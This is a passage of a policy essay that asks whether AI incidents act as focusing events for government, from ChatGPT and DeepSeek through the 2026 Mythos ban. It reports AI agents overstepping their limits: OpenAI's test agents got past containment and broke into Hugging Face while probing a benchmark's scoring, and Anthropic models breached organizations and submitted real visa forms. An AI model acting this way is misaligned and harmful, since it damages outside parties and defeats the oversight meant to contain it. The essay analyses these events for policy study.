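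He divided events into two groups. "Traditional" events concerned economic growth, technical progress and competition between countries, and included a category for games, which would cover AlphaGo. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters, which raise social and ethical questions.

| | Total mentions | Share "traditional" | Documents with a traditional one | Documents with a transformative one |
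|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | 274 | Nearly 96% | 40 | 10 |
| Indicators | 294 | 84% | 31 | 13 |

Schiff found this surprising, because by 2020 the press had reported wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, hiring software biased against women, and fatal crashes of self-driving cars. Hardly any of these incidents appear in the documents. Of the 63 documents, 57 discuss ethics and 59 discuss innovation. But agencies rarely linked ethics to actual events, and their broad statements about it often led to no specific proposal.

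The 96 percent figure somewhat overstates the contrast. The remaining 4 percent is eleven or twelve mentions spread over ten documents, so most of those documents must contain only one. The ratio is four to one when counted by document. The categories also make this result more likely, because five of the seven types of event are traditional, including technical advances and the adoption of AI by industry, which can be gradual trends. Schiff says that his definition of a focusing event is looser than Birkland's. He also did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether another reader would classify the passages the same way.

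The documents also come mostly from the executive branch, so, as Schiff points out, scandals may have influenced the public or members of Congress without appearing in agency reports. And officials can cite an event to support a policy they chose for other reasons, or be influenced by an event they never mention.

Despite these limits, the study is useful evidence of what American officials considered a good reason to act on AI. The events they cited were overwhelmingly about growth, progress and rivals. A competitor's achievement should therefore be more likely than a scandal to start a large federal AI effort. DeepSeek later provided something close to a test of this in the United States.

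### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release was less sudden for specialists, who had been using the underlying technology for more than two years, than for everyone else. It had its effect because anyone could try it. Officials and the public could learn what the system did at the same time, by typing questions into it, and ChatGPT is the clearest AI example of this simultaneous learning.

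Italy was the first country to act, and it used an existing law. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until the company changed its privacy practices. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. China issued rules for generative AI services in July. President Biden signed a long executive order on AI on October 30, two days before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

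Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, as Operation Warp Speed had, but only to make companies report on their largest training runs and safety tests. The order discusses generative AI at length without naming ChatGPT. ChatGPT started the wave of attention, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the order, because other events had happened by then. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and thousands of people, including prominent researchers, had signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing anything more powerful.

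Some policies that look like responses to ChatGPT were already under way when it was released. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and EU governments had drafted provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT made those provisions the centre of the negotiations, and the final law gave developers of large models much more detailed duties. The most forceful American AI policy of the period, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, dates from October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release.

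There were also proposals for public investment in AI. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing power and data for academic AI researchers. Although the policy window for AI was about as open as it has ever been and the plan had official backing, the government launched only a small pilot a year later, funded largely by existing budgets and company donations. In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, but Congress did not provide it.

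An American company built ChatGPT, and most of the other leading developers were also American, so the US government had no gap with a foreign rival to close. Officials who worried about ChatGPT were concerned about misuse, error and lost jobs, and they turned to regulation. This fits the distinction between harms and achievements, if we add that an achievement by a country's own companies can look more like a hazard than a challenge.

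### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model for anyone to download on January 20, 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and on several tests it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had first been shown four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, far below what people assumed American companies were spending.

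Investors reacted a week after the model's release. On Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record. Neither the release nor the model's cost, which DeepSeek had published in December, easily explains that timing. But by that Monday, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Attention had risen suddenly, much as it did in 1957, when Sputnik's radio signals made Soviet rocketry hard to ignore.

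The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the market fell. Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, used the phrase on the Senate floor, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

Critics of the comparison had a good case. Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 came after a similar American model. The cost figure of under $6 million left out DeepSeek's earlier research and the price of its chips. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly what one should expect given how quickly the cost of AI was already falling. He concluded that chip restrictions, which he already favoured, mattered more than ever, so he also had a proposal to attach to the event. But Eisenhower had good grounds for playing down Sputnik too, and Congress acted anyway, so an event can prompt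 a government to act even when people misjudge the technology.

The better argument against calling this a focusing event is that the government did little in response. Much of what might look like a response began before the market fell on January 27. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on January 21. Trump's order calling for a national AI action plan is dated January 23, and the administration published the plan in July, roughly on the schedule the order had set.

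The policies that can be traced to DeepSeek are narrower, and most concern only that company's products. Texas banned the app from state devices within days, several federal bodies told staff not to use it, and members of Congress proposed a ban on all federal devices. Italy and Australia also imposed restrictions. Senators cited DeepSeek when they asked for tighter chip controls, and in April the administration required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but in July it said it would grant the licences. In September a federal testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found weaker and less secure than American ones.

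The economist Alex Tabarrok has compared the US response to DeepSeek with its response to Sputnik, when the country spent more on science, welcomed foreign talent and continued to lower trade barriers. He argues that after DeepSeek it did nearly the opposite, cutting research, creating obstacles for foreign students and raising tariffs. The contrast describes the two governments fairly, but it is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's effect, because the administration had other reasons for those policies and would probably have pursued them if R1 had never appeared.

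Private investment may explain more of the difference between the American responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek. In 1957 no American company was going to launch satellites without a government contract. By 2025 American companies already planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the president could announce that spending alongside their executives. A government that believes its industry will win the race has little reason to start its own programme. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Congress didn't take up the proposal, even after DeepSeek emerged as a rival and unsettled the stock market for about a week.

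Schiff's evidence suggested that a competitor's achievement was the most promising kind of event. R1 was such an achievement, but it had little effect. It may have been too small, because it showed a rival catching up rather than pulling ahead. A Chinese system that could do something no American system could would be a stronger test.

### The model releases of 2026

In 2026, news about new models increasingly focused on their dangers. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Fable 5 in June, and in September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework and covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

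A rating like this meets the test of harm better than a Go match does, since the developer itself declares that serious harm is possible, but it does worse on most of the other tests. Nothing visible happens when a model crosses a threshold, and the possible victims are spread across every network in the world. The company also knows first, so it can choose the day of the announcement and present the danger together with its own safeguards. Birkland's fifth test is meant to exclude this kind of head start. In form, the rating is more like a change in an indicator than a visible event such as a satellite passing overhead.

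Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days after its launch. Where the suspension belongs on the scale depends on who required it and why, and until that is clear it should not count as evidence for either side. If a government ordered it because of the model's capabilities, it would belong at the second step, as a rule enforced against a single product, and would be more drastic than anything Washington did about ChatGPT. The nearest precedent would be Italy's four-week interruption of ChatGPT, but that concerned privacy rather than capabilities. If Anthropic acted alone, the suspension was not a state response, although companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid government restrictions.

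## Have AI accidents and attacks acted as focusing events?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Reports of other intrusions followed through the autumn. These incidents gave officials a reason to open inquiries and to demand faster reporting from AI companies. They have had much less effect on the law, and none of the federal measures described here would have the government build or run advanced AI itself.

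### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that several of its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. A model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and they were running with reduced safeguards.

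Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to pass a benchmark test and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. It counted about 700 of some 1,200 agents as having joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
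| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI system |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this |
| August 5 | OpenAI describes, at a security conference, how the agents worked together |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page one |

The attack was sudden to outsiders and, as of July, rare. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes it as different from anything the company had handled before, because an AI system had carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI had more notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments for weeks, and that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.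 The attack also meets the concentration criterion because it hit a definable victim.

The test of simultaneous knowledge is harder to apply, because the companies knew before officials or the public did. The public learned the basic facts soon afterward, hearing of the intrusion three days after it ended and of OpenAI's part a day after OpenAI worked it out. The fuller explanation took another five weeks, and OpenAI had a large say in it, whereas government investigators decide what to examine after an airliner crash. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their review did not cover the earlier warning signs.

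Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The public knew from July 21 that the agents were OpenAI's.

Knowing whose agents they were doesn't settle who is to blame. OpenAI has described what Deborah Stone calls an inadvertent cause, in which a deliberate action, here a test, has effects that nobody intended. OpenAI (2026) first presented the episode as a security incident that it was addressing with Hugging Face as a partner. The missed warnings support a harsher account, in which the company knew enough to stop but carried on. In a third account, the technology is to blame because the agents did things their task didn't call for, which would make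 this a problem for the whole industry. The first account suggests better test procedures, the second a lawsuit, and the third limits on what anyone may build.

As a focusing event, the attack was weakest on visible harm. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it saw no evidence of tampering with the public models that other developers download. It was still checking for effects on customers' data when it published these findings. Nobody could photograph the damage the way they had photographed the oiled birds in Alaska. Hugging Face also reported that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of its own. The industry can therefore argue, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, that the accident proved the defences worked.

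But an event can also pass the harm test by revealing that worse is possible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It lacked two escalations, since the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control. Those are large differences, and someone less worried could reasonably treat them as all that separates an accident from a catastrophe. His argument also takes some explaining, which is a disadvantage in a focusing event, whereas the harm from eleven million gallons of oil on a beach was obvious.

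### Incidents that came to light late

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident prompted other companies to search their own records, although Anthropic might have found the problem anyway. Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions. These disclosures made it harder to blame the problem on one company's carelessness.

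AI agents also accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, at least ten weeks later. A health portal is a more alarming target than a software repository, and the people who depend on it are a clear community of interest. If the agents had visibly disrupted the service in June, this could have been a stronger focusing event than the attack on Hugging Face. But by the time officials heard about the incident, it was long over and there had been months of similar news.

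Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

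| | Hugging Face (July) | Anthropic's three breaches (from April) | Medicare portal (June) | Visa applications (May–August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rare | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harm or threat | Limited harm, larger threat | Limited harm, larger threat | Threat | Weak threat |
| Concentrated on a place or group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and public learn together | Nearly | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
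| Time from first act to disclosure | Under a week | Three to four months | At least ten weeks | Four to five months |
| Attributable | Yes, but blame disputed | Yes, once disclosed | Yes, once disclosed | Yes, once disclosed |

The delays matter more than the individual scores. An earthquake is immediately obvious, and so was Sputnik once it was transmitting. An AI agent can enter a system and go unnoticed for months, and the company that built it may be the first to find out. That company can then choose when to publish and can announce the remedy at the same time. The incidents of 2026 therefore reached officials more like audit findings than accidents. The Hugging Face attack was an exception, mainly because the victim detected it and disclosed it first.

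### What governments did

The next table places the main responses on the four-step scale. The last column matters because a measure that follows an incident may have other causes.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Step | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed September 30 | 1, and 2 if it leads to enforcement | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part |
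| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | September | 1 | Direct: it concerns the Hugging Face breach |
| US–China incident channel | Announced September 25 | 1 | General: it deals with AI incidents as a class |
| White House accord | September 29 | Between 1 and 2 | Indirect |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | 1 | Absent from the announcement, present in its work |
| Demand that companies report incidents | October 9 | Between 1 and 2 | Direct: the visa applications |
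| Justice Department task force | October 13 | 2, through existing law | Weak: it is aimed at misuse |
| California lawsuit against OpenAI | November | 2, through existing law | Direct |
| California expert panel's proposals | November 18 | 2, if the legislature adopts them | Direct |

The timing of a government action can wrongly suggest that an AI attack prompted it. On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. This was two months after the Hugging Face affair became public, but the FTC's inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the affair. If so, the disclosure can't have started the inquiry, though it may well have widened it. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes an order to strengthen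 cyber defences with AI and to coordinate with companies on security. President Trump signed it on June 2, almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it wasn't a response to that attack.

Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is a much clearer case, since he opened it over the breach. It is also the kind of response that Birkland's theory predicts best. The incident channel with China, which Washington announced after Trump met President Xi Jinping, is harder to classify. It is coordination in the ordinary sense, but it funds no work and requires nothing of the companies, so it stays at the first step. The incidents gave both governments an obvious subject to discuss, though rivalry in AI would have given them reasons to talk without any attack.

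The September 29 accord comes closest to a set of rules, but it is voluntary. AI companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump, who had discussed AI risks with technology executives over lunch that day, calls the promises "morally binding". The White House had more than cyberattacks to worry about. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Many people blamed AI for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

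Hours after the lunch, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the order, the new name better captures the technology's promise. This fits what Baumgartner and Jones wrote about policy images, since an administration that wants to leave an industry alone has good reason to defend the industry's image.

### What the Super Intelligence Force does

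Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to the September order, which seems doubtful because that order deals with terminology. Despite its name, the Force is a policy committee, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory, and its main product will be a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

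The founders of the White House AI task force talked about competition. Trump wanted it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first was high. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reflects the same priority. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just dismissed AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe as alarmist, though he agreed that the laboratories had to accept responsibility. Schiff found similar priorities in federal documents from before 2021, which cited growth and rivalry far more often than accidents.

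The visa applications then prompted the Force's first action. On October 9, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the White House had taken a more active stance after Anthropic described incidents involving government systems. The White House insisted that AI developers disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, also connects the Force's first action to the visa applications. This link between incident and response is about as direct as any in this literature.

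It is surprising that this incident had that effect, because it did the least damage of the four in the table and is the weakest by the six tests. It probably still did so because the website belonged to the federal government, which made officials the victims, and because a body created five days earlier had no record yet. No such body was in place in July, when a far more serious attack on a private company led to no comparable federal demand. Disaster scholars would recognize this pattern from earlier decades, when earthquake engineers and flood reformers mattered because they were in place before disasters happened.

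"Mandate" may be too strong a word for the October 9 demand. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on October 17 Clayton used the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But if mandatory reporting was still under consideration then, the companies had presumably been under political pressure since October 9 rather than a new legal duty.

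The Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, will design the system for companies to warn the government of breaches. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training.

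The Justice Department set up its own task force that month and announced it on November 5. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organizations, fraudsters and others who misuse AI. It extends existing work, having taken over a similar group that the department had announced in January. Its purpose is related to the summer's incidents but does not fit them well, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for a spy or a fraudster.

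By early December the federal approach was still voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes a meeting between the government and companies including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and they wanted the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027. These dates at least make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

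### California takes up the issue

California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a panel of four experts after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the panel's proposals. State officials could order the emergency shutdown of an AI system if its developer refused to contain it. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors don't depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now. The government could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

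The shutdown power has drawn the most attention, but it would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI failed to notice in time what its agents were doing rather than refusing to contain them. A 48-hour deadline addresses the problem more directly, but it works only once a company knows that something has happened. Better auditing and a requirement that developers prove they can shut their models down fit the problem best.

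One of the panel's ideas has no obvious connection with runaway agents. It would use a surcharge on auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service that would give more people access to AI. The proposal is small, and it is the only one on the panel's list that involves building something. CalCompute already had supporters, including Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who had backed funding for it during his campaign. If the legislature agrees, a security scare will have created the opportunity to pass an old proposal for public investment, as Sputnik did for school aid.

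In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents. A court could therefore decide who was to blame, which the company's own report left open. Newsom also has political reasons to act, since many people expect him to run for president and he accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. The move to the states resembles the change of venue in Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

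None of these measures amounts to state direction of AI. The federal programme that comes closest is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language summary of a White House fact sheet, gives the programme's budget as more than $5 billion. The programme belongs at the third step, but it dates from 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not produce it. The fact sheet justifies it by breakthroughs in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing, and nobody in the administration seems to have used the incidents to argue for expanding it.

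### Is pressure building, or are incidents becoming routine?

The autumn's events could be the early stages of a larger change. At the start of October a senior official called warnings about AI alarmist, and two weeks later another was considering compulsory reports. A state government, a court and possibly a new Congress have become involved. In November, Christiano was still using the July attack to explain why AI companies should slow down. If accumulated experience matters more than a single shock, as O'Donovan argues, each new disclosure increases the effect of the next.

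There is just as good a case that people are getting used to AI incidents. In November, Zvi noted another rise in cyber incidents in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*. In most cases, organizations said that no attack had taken place, and that AI had overloaded their systems or a hurried security repair had crashed them. Zvi plainly doubted some of these explanations, but they leave the public with no clear event to react to. The companies at the centre of the summer's incidents were also doing business as usual. The same issue covers new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Anthropic's initial public offering.

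The new reporting system could support either outcome. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A regular count of incidents could eventually become the indicator that officials can't ignore. But reporting could also reduce each break-in to routine agency paperwork. And if the accord and the reporting demand satisfy enough people, they may delay a correction, as small concessions do in the punctuated equilibrium model.

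To tell these readings apart, it would be more useful to compare the responses to similar incidents than to count incidents. The count alone won't distinguish them, because a duty to report and better detection will each raise it even if nothing else changes. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website over the summer. The model had done no damage, but the White House made a public demand of the whole industry that same month. If an equally harmless incident comes to light late in 2027, a binding rule in response would mean that pressure has grown, while logging the report and doing nothing more would mean that such incidents have become routine. The victim would have to be similar as well, because the federal government reacted faster to an intrusion on its own website than to one on a company's.

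The way officials describe the incidents would also be evidence, because pressure should accumulate only if people see the break-ins as one unsolved problem. Bills and hearings that list Hugging Face, Medicare and the State Department together would suggest that they see them this way. If each agency treats its own case as a faulty test or a badly protected website, ten more incidents may add little pressure. Press coverage and internet searches per incident could show whether the public is losing interest, though officials might keep working on the problem after the public has lost interest.

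Some events that look decisive would be weaker evidence than they seem. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate technology companies, but mainly over their dealings with the Trump administration. Those hearings could be dramatic without adding to the pressure over runaway agents. A recommendation in February for compulsory reporting would also be weak evidence, because governments adopt reporting rules both when they are alarmed and when they want to make a problem manageable. A power to stop a test or delay a model, or a large budget for the government to do its own testing, would be much harder to explain as routine administration.

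## Are future AI events likely to be sudden, vivid and attributable?

A few probably will be, but most of the events that people in AI policy expect would lack at least one of these qualities. They call an event that would make an extreme future risk vivid to officials and the public a "warning shot", and many hope that one will change what governments are willing to do. Anton Leicht's early 2025 essay *Against Wake-Up Calls* makes the fullest case against relying on warning shots. Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI may advance without any shock, that people may not realize a shock involved AI, and that the first shock they do recognize may be about the wrong thing. Enough has happened since then to test most of his argument.

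### Safeguards and small harms

Leicht expected safeguards to change who could do harm with AI. Early models were rarely good enough to help a criminal much. Later ones would be, but they would refuse dangerous requests, and other checks would catch many of those that got through, so amateurs would mostly fail. A determined group might still find a loophole or steal a model, and it might do damage in proportion to its effort. The public would then see no small disasters before a large one. Leicht allowed that this might change if open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, caught up with the best closed ones.

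Small and medium harms from AI-assisted computer crime have become common. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* reports that a 26-year-old allegedly hacked several South Korean banks with Claude Code and a Chinese open-source tool, and that another group attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. Open models are close behind closed ones. In June, CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cited a Stanford index in which the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent on a popular leaderboard.

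Leicht was therefore wrong about the small harms, at least in this field, but right that they might not cause alarm, since none of these attacks caused a national shock in the United States. His reasoning may still hold for biological weapons, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and some expertise. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper expects most threats of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to come from open models or from closed ones with poor safeguards. If he is right, an attacker could avoid the best safeguards by choosing a model without them.

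Leicht also assumes here that somebody is trying to do harm. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal involved. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in Fortune (2026) that focusing on testing models before release misses this danger, because companies already use their most advanced systems extensively internally.

### Near misses

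Leicht thinks near misses have almost no political effect. A test that catches an unreliable model, or a supplier's last-minute refusal to sell a pathogen to an AI agent, is a good example for a presentation but doesn't make national headlines. If AI disasters become more likely without small ones happening first, the public will see little change until a large one occurs. A near miss can meet Birkland's criterion of harm, but only if somebody notices it.

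One recent episode supports Leicht. Big Technology cites a report that armed American troops, with military aircraft in the air, nearly boarded a Chinese ship before the military realized it was acting on a chatbot's mistake. The report says the incident "almost started a war", but Big Technology describes the report as widely ignored.

Mythos is the best evidence against Leicht's view, and he helped to document it. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how President Trump signed an order on June 2 setting up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It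 lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

Saunders adds in *AIPolitics 21* that Anthropic received the ban in a letter from the Commerce Secretary on a Friday evening and within hours had switched off its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for every customer. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was therefore a government restriction, which puts it at the second step of the scale. The immediate reason was a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models, and no disaster had happened.

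Leicht later explained Mythos's effect in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from before the 2026 midterm elections. Banks worried about cyberattacks had contacted the Treasury, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become involved, and the matter had escalated. The effect of a near miss may therefore depend less on headlines than on whether it frightens an industry with access to officials. Leicht also thinks the administration overreacted because it had ignored the problem for so long that it had no milder measure ready, much like the government in the threshold example.

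### Job losses

In 2025 Leicht expected AI to reduce employment too gradually to shock anyone. Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer graduates each year, and new companies would create slightly fewer jobs. No region would empty out as some did in the nineteenth century, so people would have no obvious moment to demand action.

The American figures for 2026 mostly fit this prediction, because job cuts that fall one month and jump the next are hard to treat as a crisis. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of the same data, reports that employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, and 142,393 since January. The average from January to October was about 12,100 a month, so November was unusually bad. But total cuts since January were 41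 percent lower than a year earlier, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.1 percent in October. A month earlier, The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) had reported that economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason employers gave for cuts in 2026.

Leicht now thinks a fairly small loss of jobs could cause a political crisis if it were concentrated enough. His hypothetical example in the interview is a headline about AI suddenly eliminating 20,000 jobs somewhere. He expects politicians on both sides to use such a story, particularly if the victims are young graduates, because many voters have children hoping for the same careers. November's total was about as large, but it was spread across industries including consumer goods and insurance. The same number at one company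 or in one city would come much closer to a focusing event.

Claims that AI caused layoffs are doubtful because employers choose the explanation. Leicht says some employers already blame AI for cuts that have little to do with it because it is a convenient story. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) likewise found that labour data did not support employers' claims. But officials respond to the explanation people accept, whether or not it is correct, so a company that falsely blamed AI for a mass layoff could still start a political fight about AI.

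### Will anyone know in time that AI was involved?

Leicht's concern about attribution is mainly that it may come too late. After a cyberattack, people first deal with the blackout or the ransom demand, and an attack that used AI may look like the work of unusually good hackers. The government might then tighten security rules for power companies without regulating AI models. Attribution would be even slower after an epidemic. Scientists can take years to trace a pathogen's origin, if they ever agree on it, and officials would have turned to other subjects by then.

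The Hugging Face attack suggests that he was too pessimistic about cyberattacks, since the public learned whose agents were responsible within days of first hearing about it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, notes that Hugging Face had already suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. Digital Spirits describes a second case, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig used forensic evidence to attribute to an AI agent working from start to finish. An agent that takes tens of thousands of actions may leave more traces than a careful human.

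Establishing which company's model was responsible is harder. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, points out that Hugging Face had not named OpenAI, so OpenAI could have said nothing. Sometimes the victim doesn't know about the intrusion. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), the former Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner cites claims that AI agents reached sensitive systems at Indian organizations without the organizations noticing. AI companies can disclose which model was responsible in such cases, as several did in 2026.

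Companies need a reason to disclose what they find, though. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that after the Mythos ban, a company that found dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government. They call the likely result "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to see and miss what companies hide. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a draft bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require incident reports from any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. But if an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, the model's developer has no record of the attack to report.

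Even with a full record, people could disagree about how much AI had contributed. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If investigators found that a bomber had asked a chatbot for advice, AI companies could plausibly reply that the bomber would have succeeded without it.

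### Which shock comes first

Leicht also worries that the first big shock will concern a minor risk. His example is a faked video of a senior official that sets off a stock market panic. Politicians would take positions and write laws with that event in mind, and these would still be in place when a more serious danger appeared. He compares the result to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

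The response to Mythos partly supports his view. The review system lets the government and the defenders of important software see a powerful model early enough to repair the flaws it finds. Leicht argues that this makes sense for cyberattacks but would do little against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

Leicht's claim that only the first shock really counts looks weaker, because the administration changed course twice in June alone and made new demands in October after learning about the visa applications. But voluntary arrangements are easy to change. Klonick expects an AI law to be much harder to undo and compares it to the rules behind cookie notices, which survive even though people know they are fairly ineffective. Leicht may therefore be right about the first major statute.

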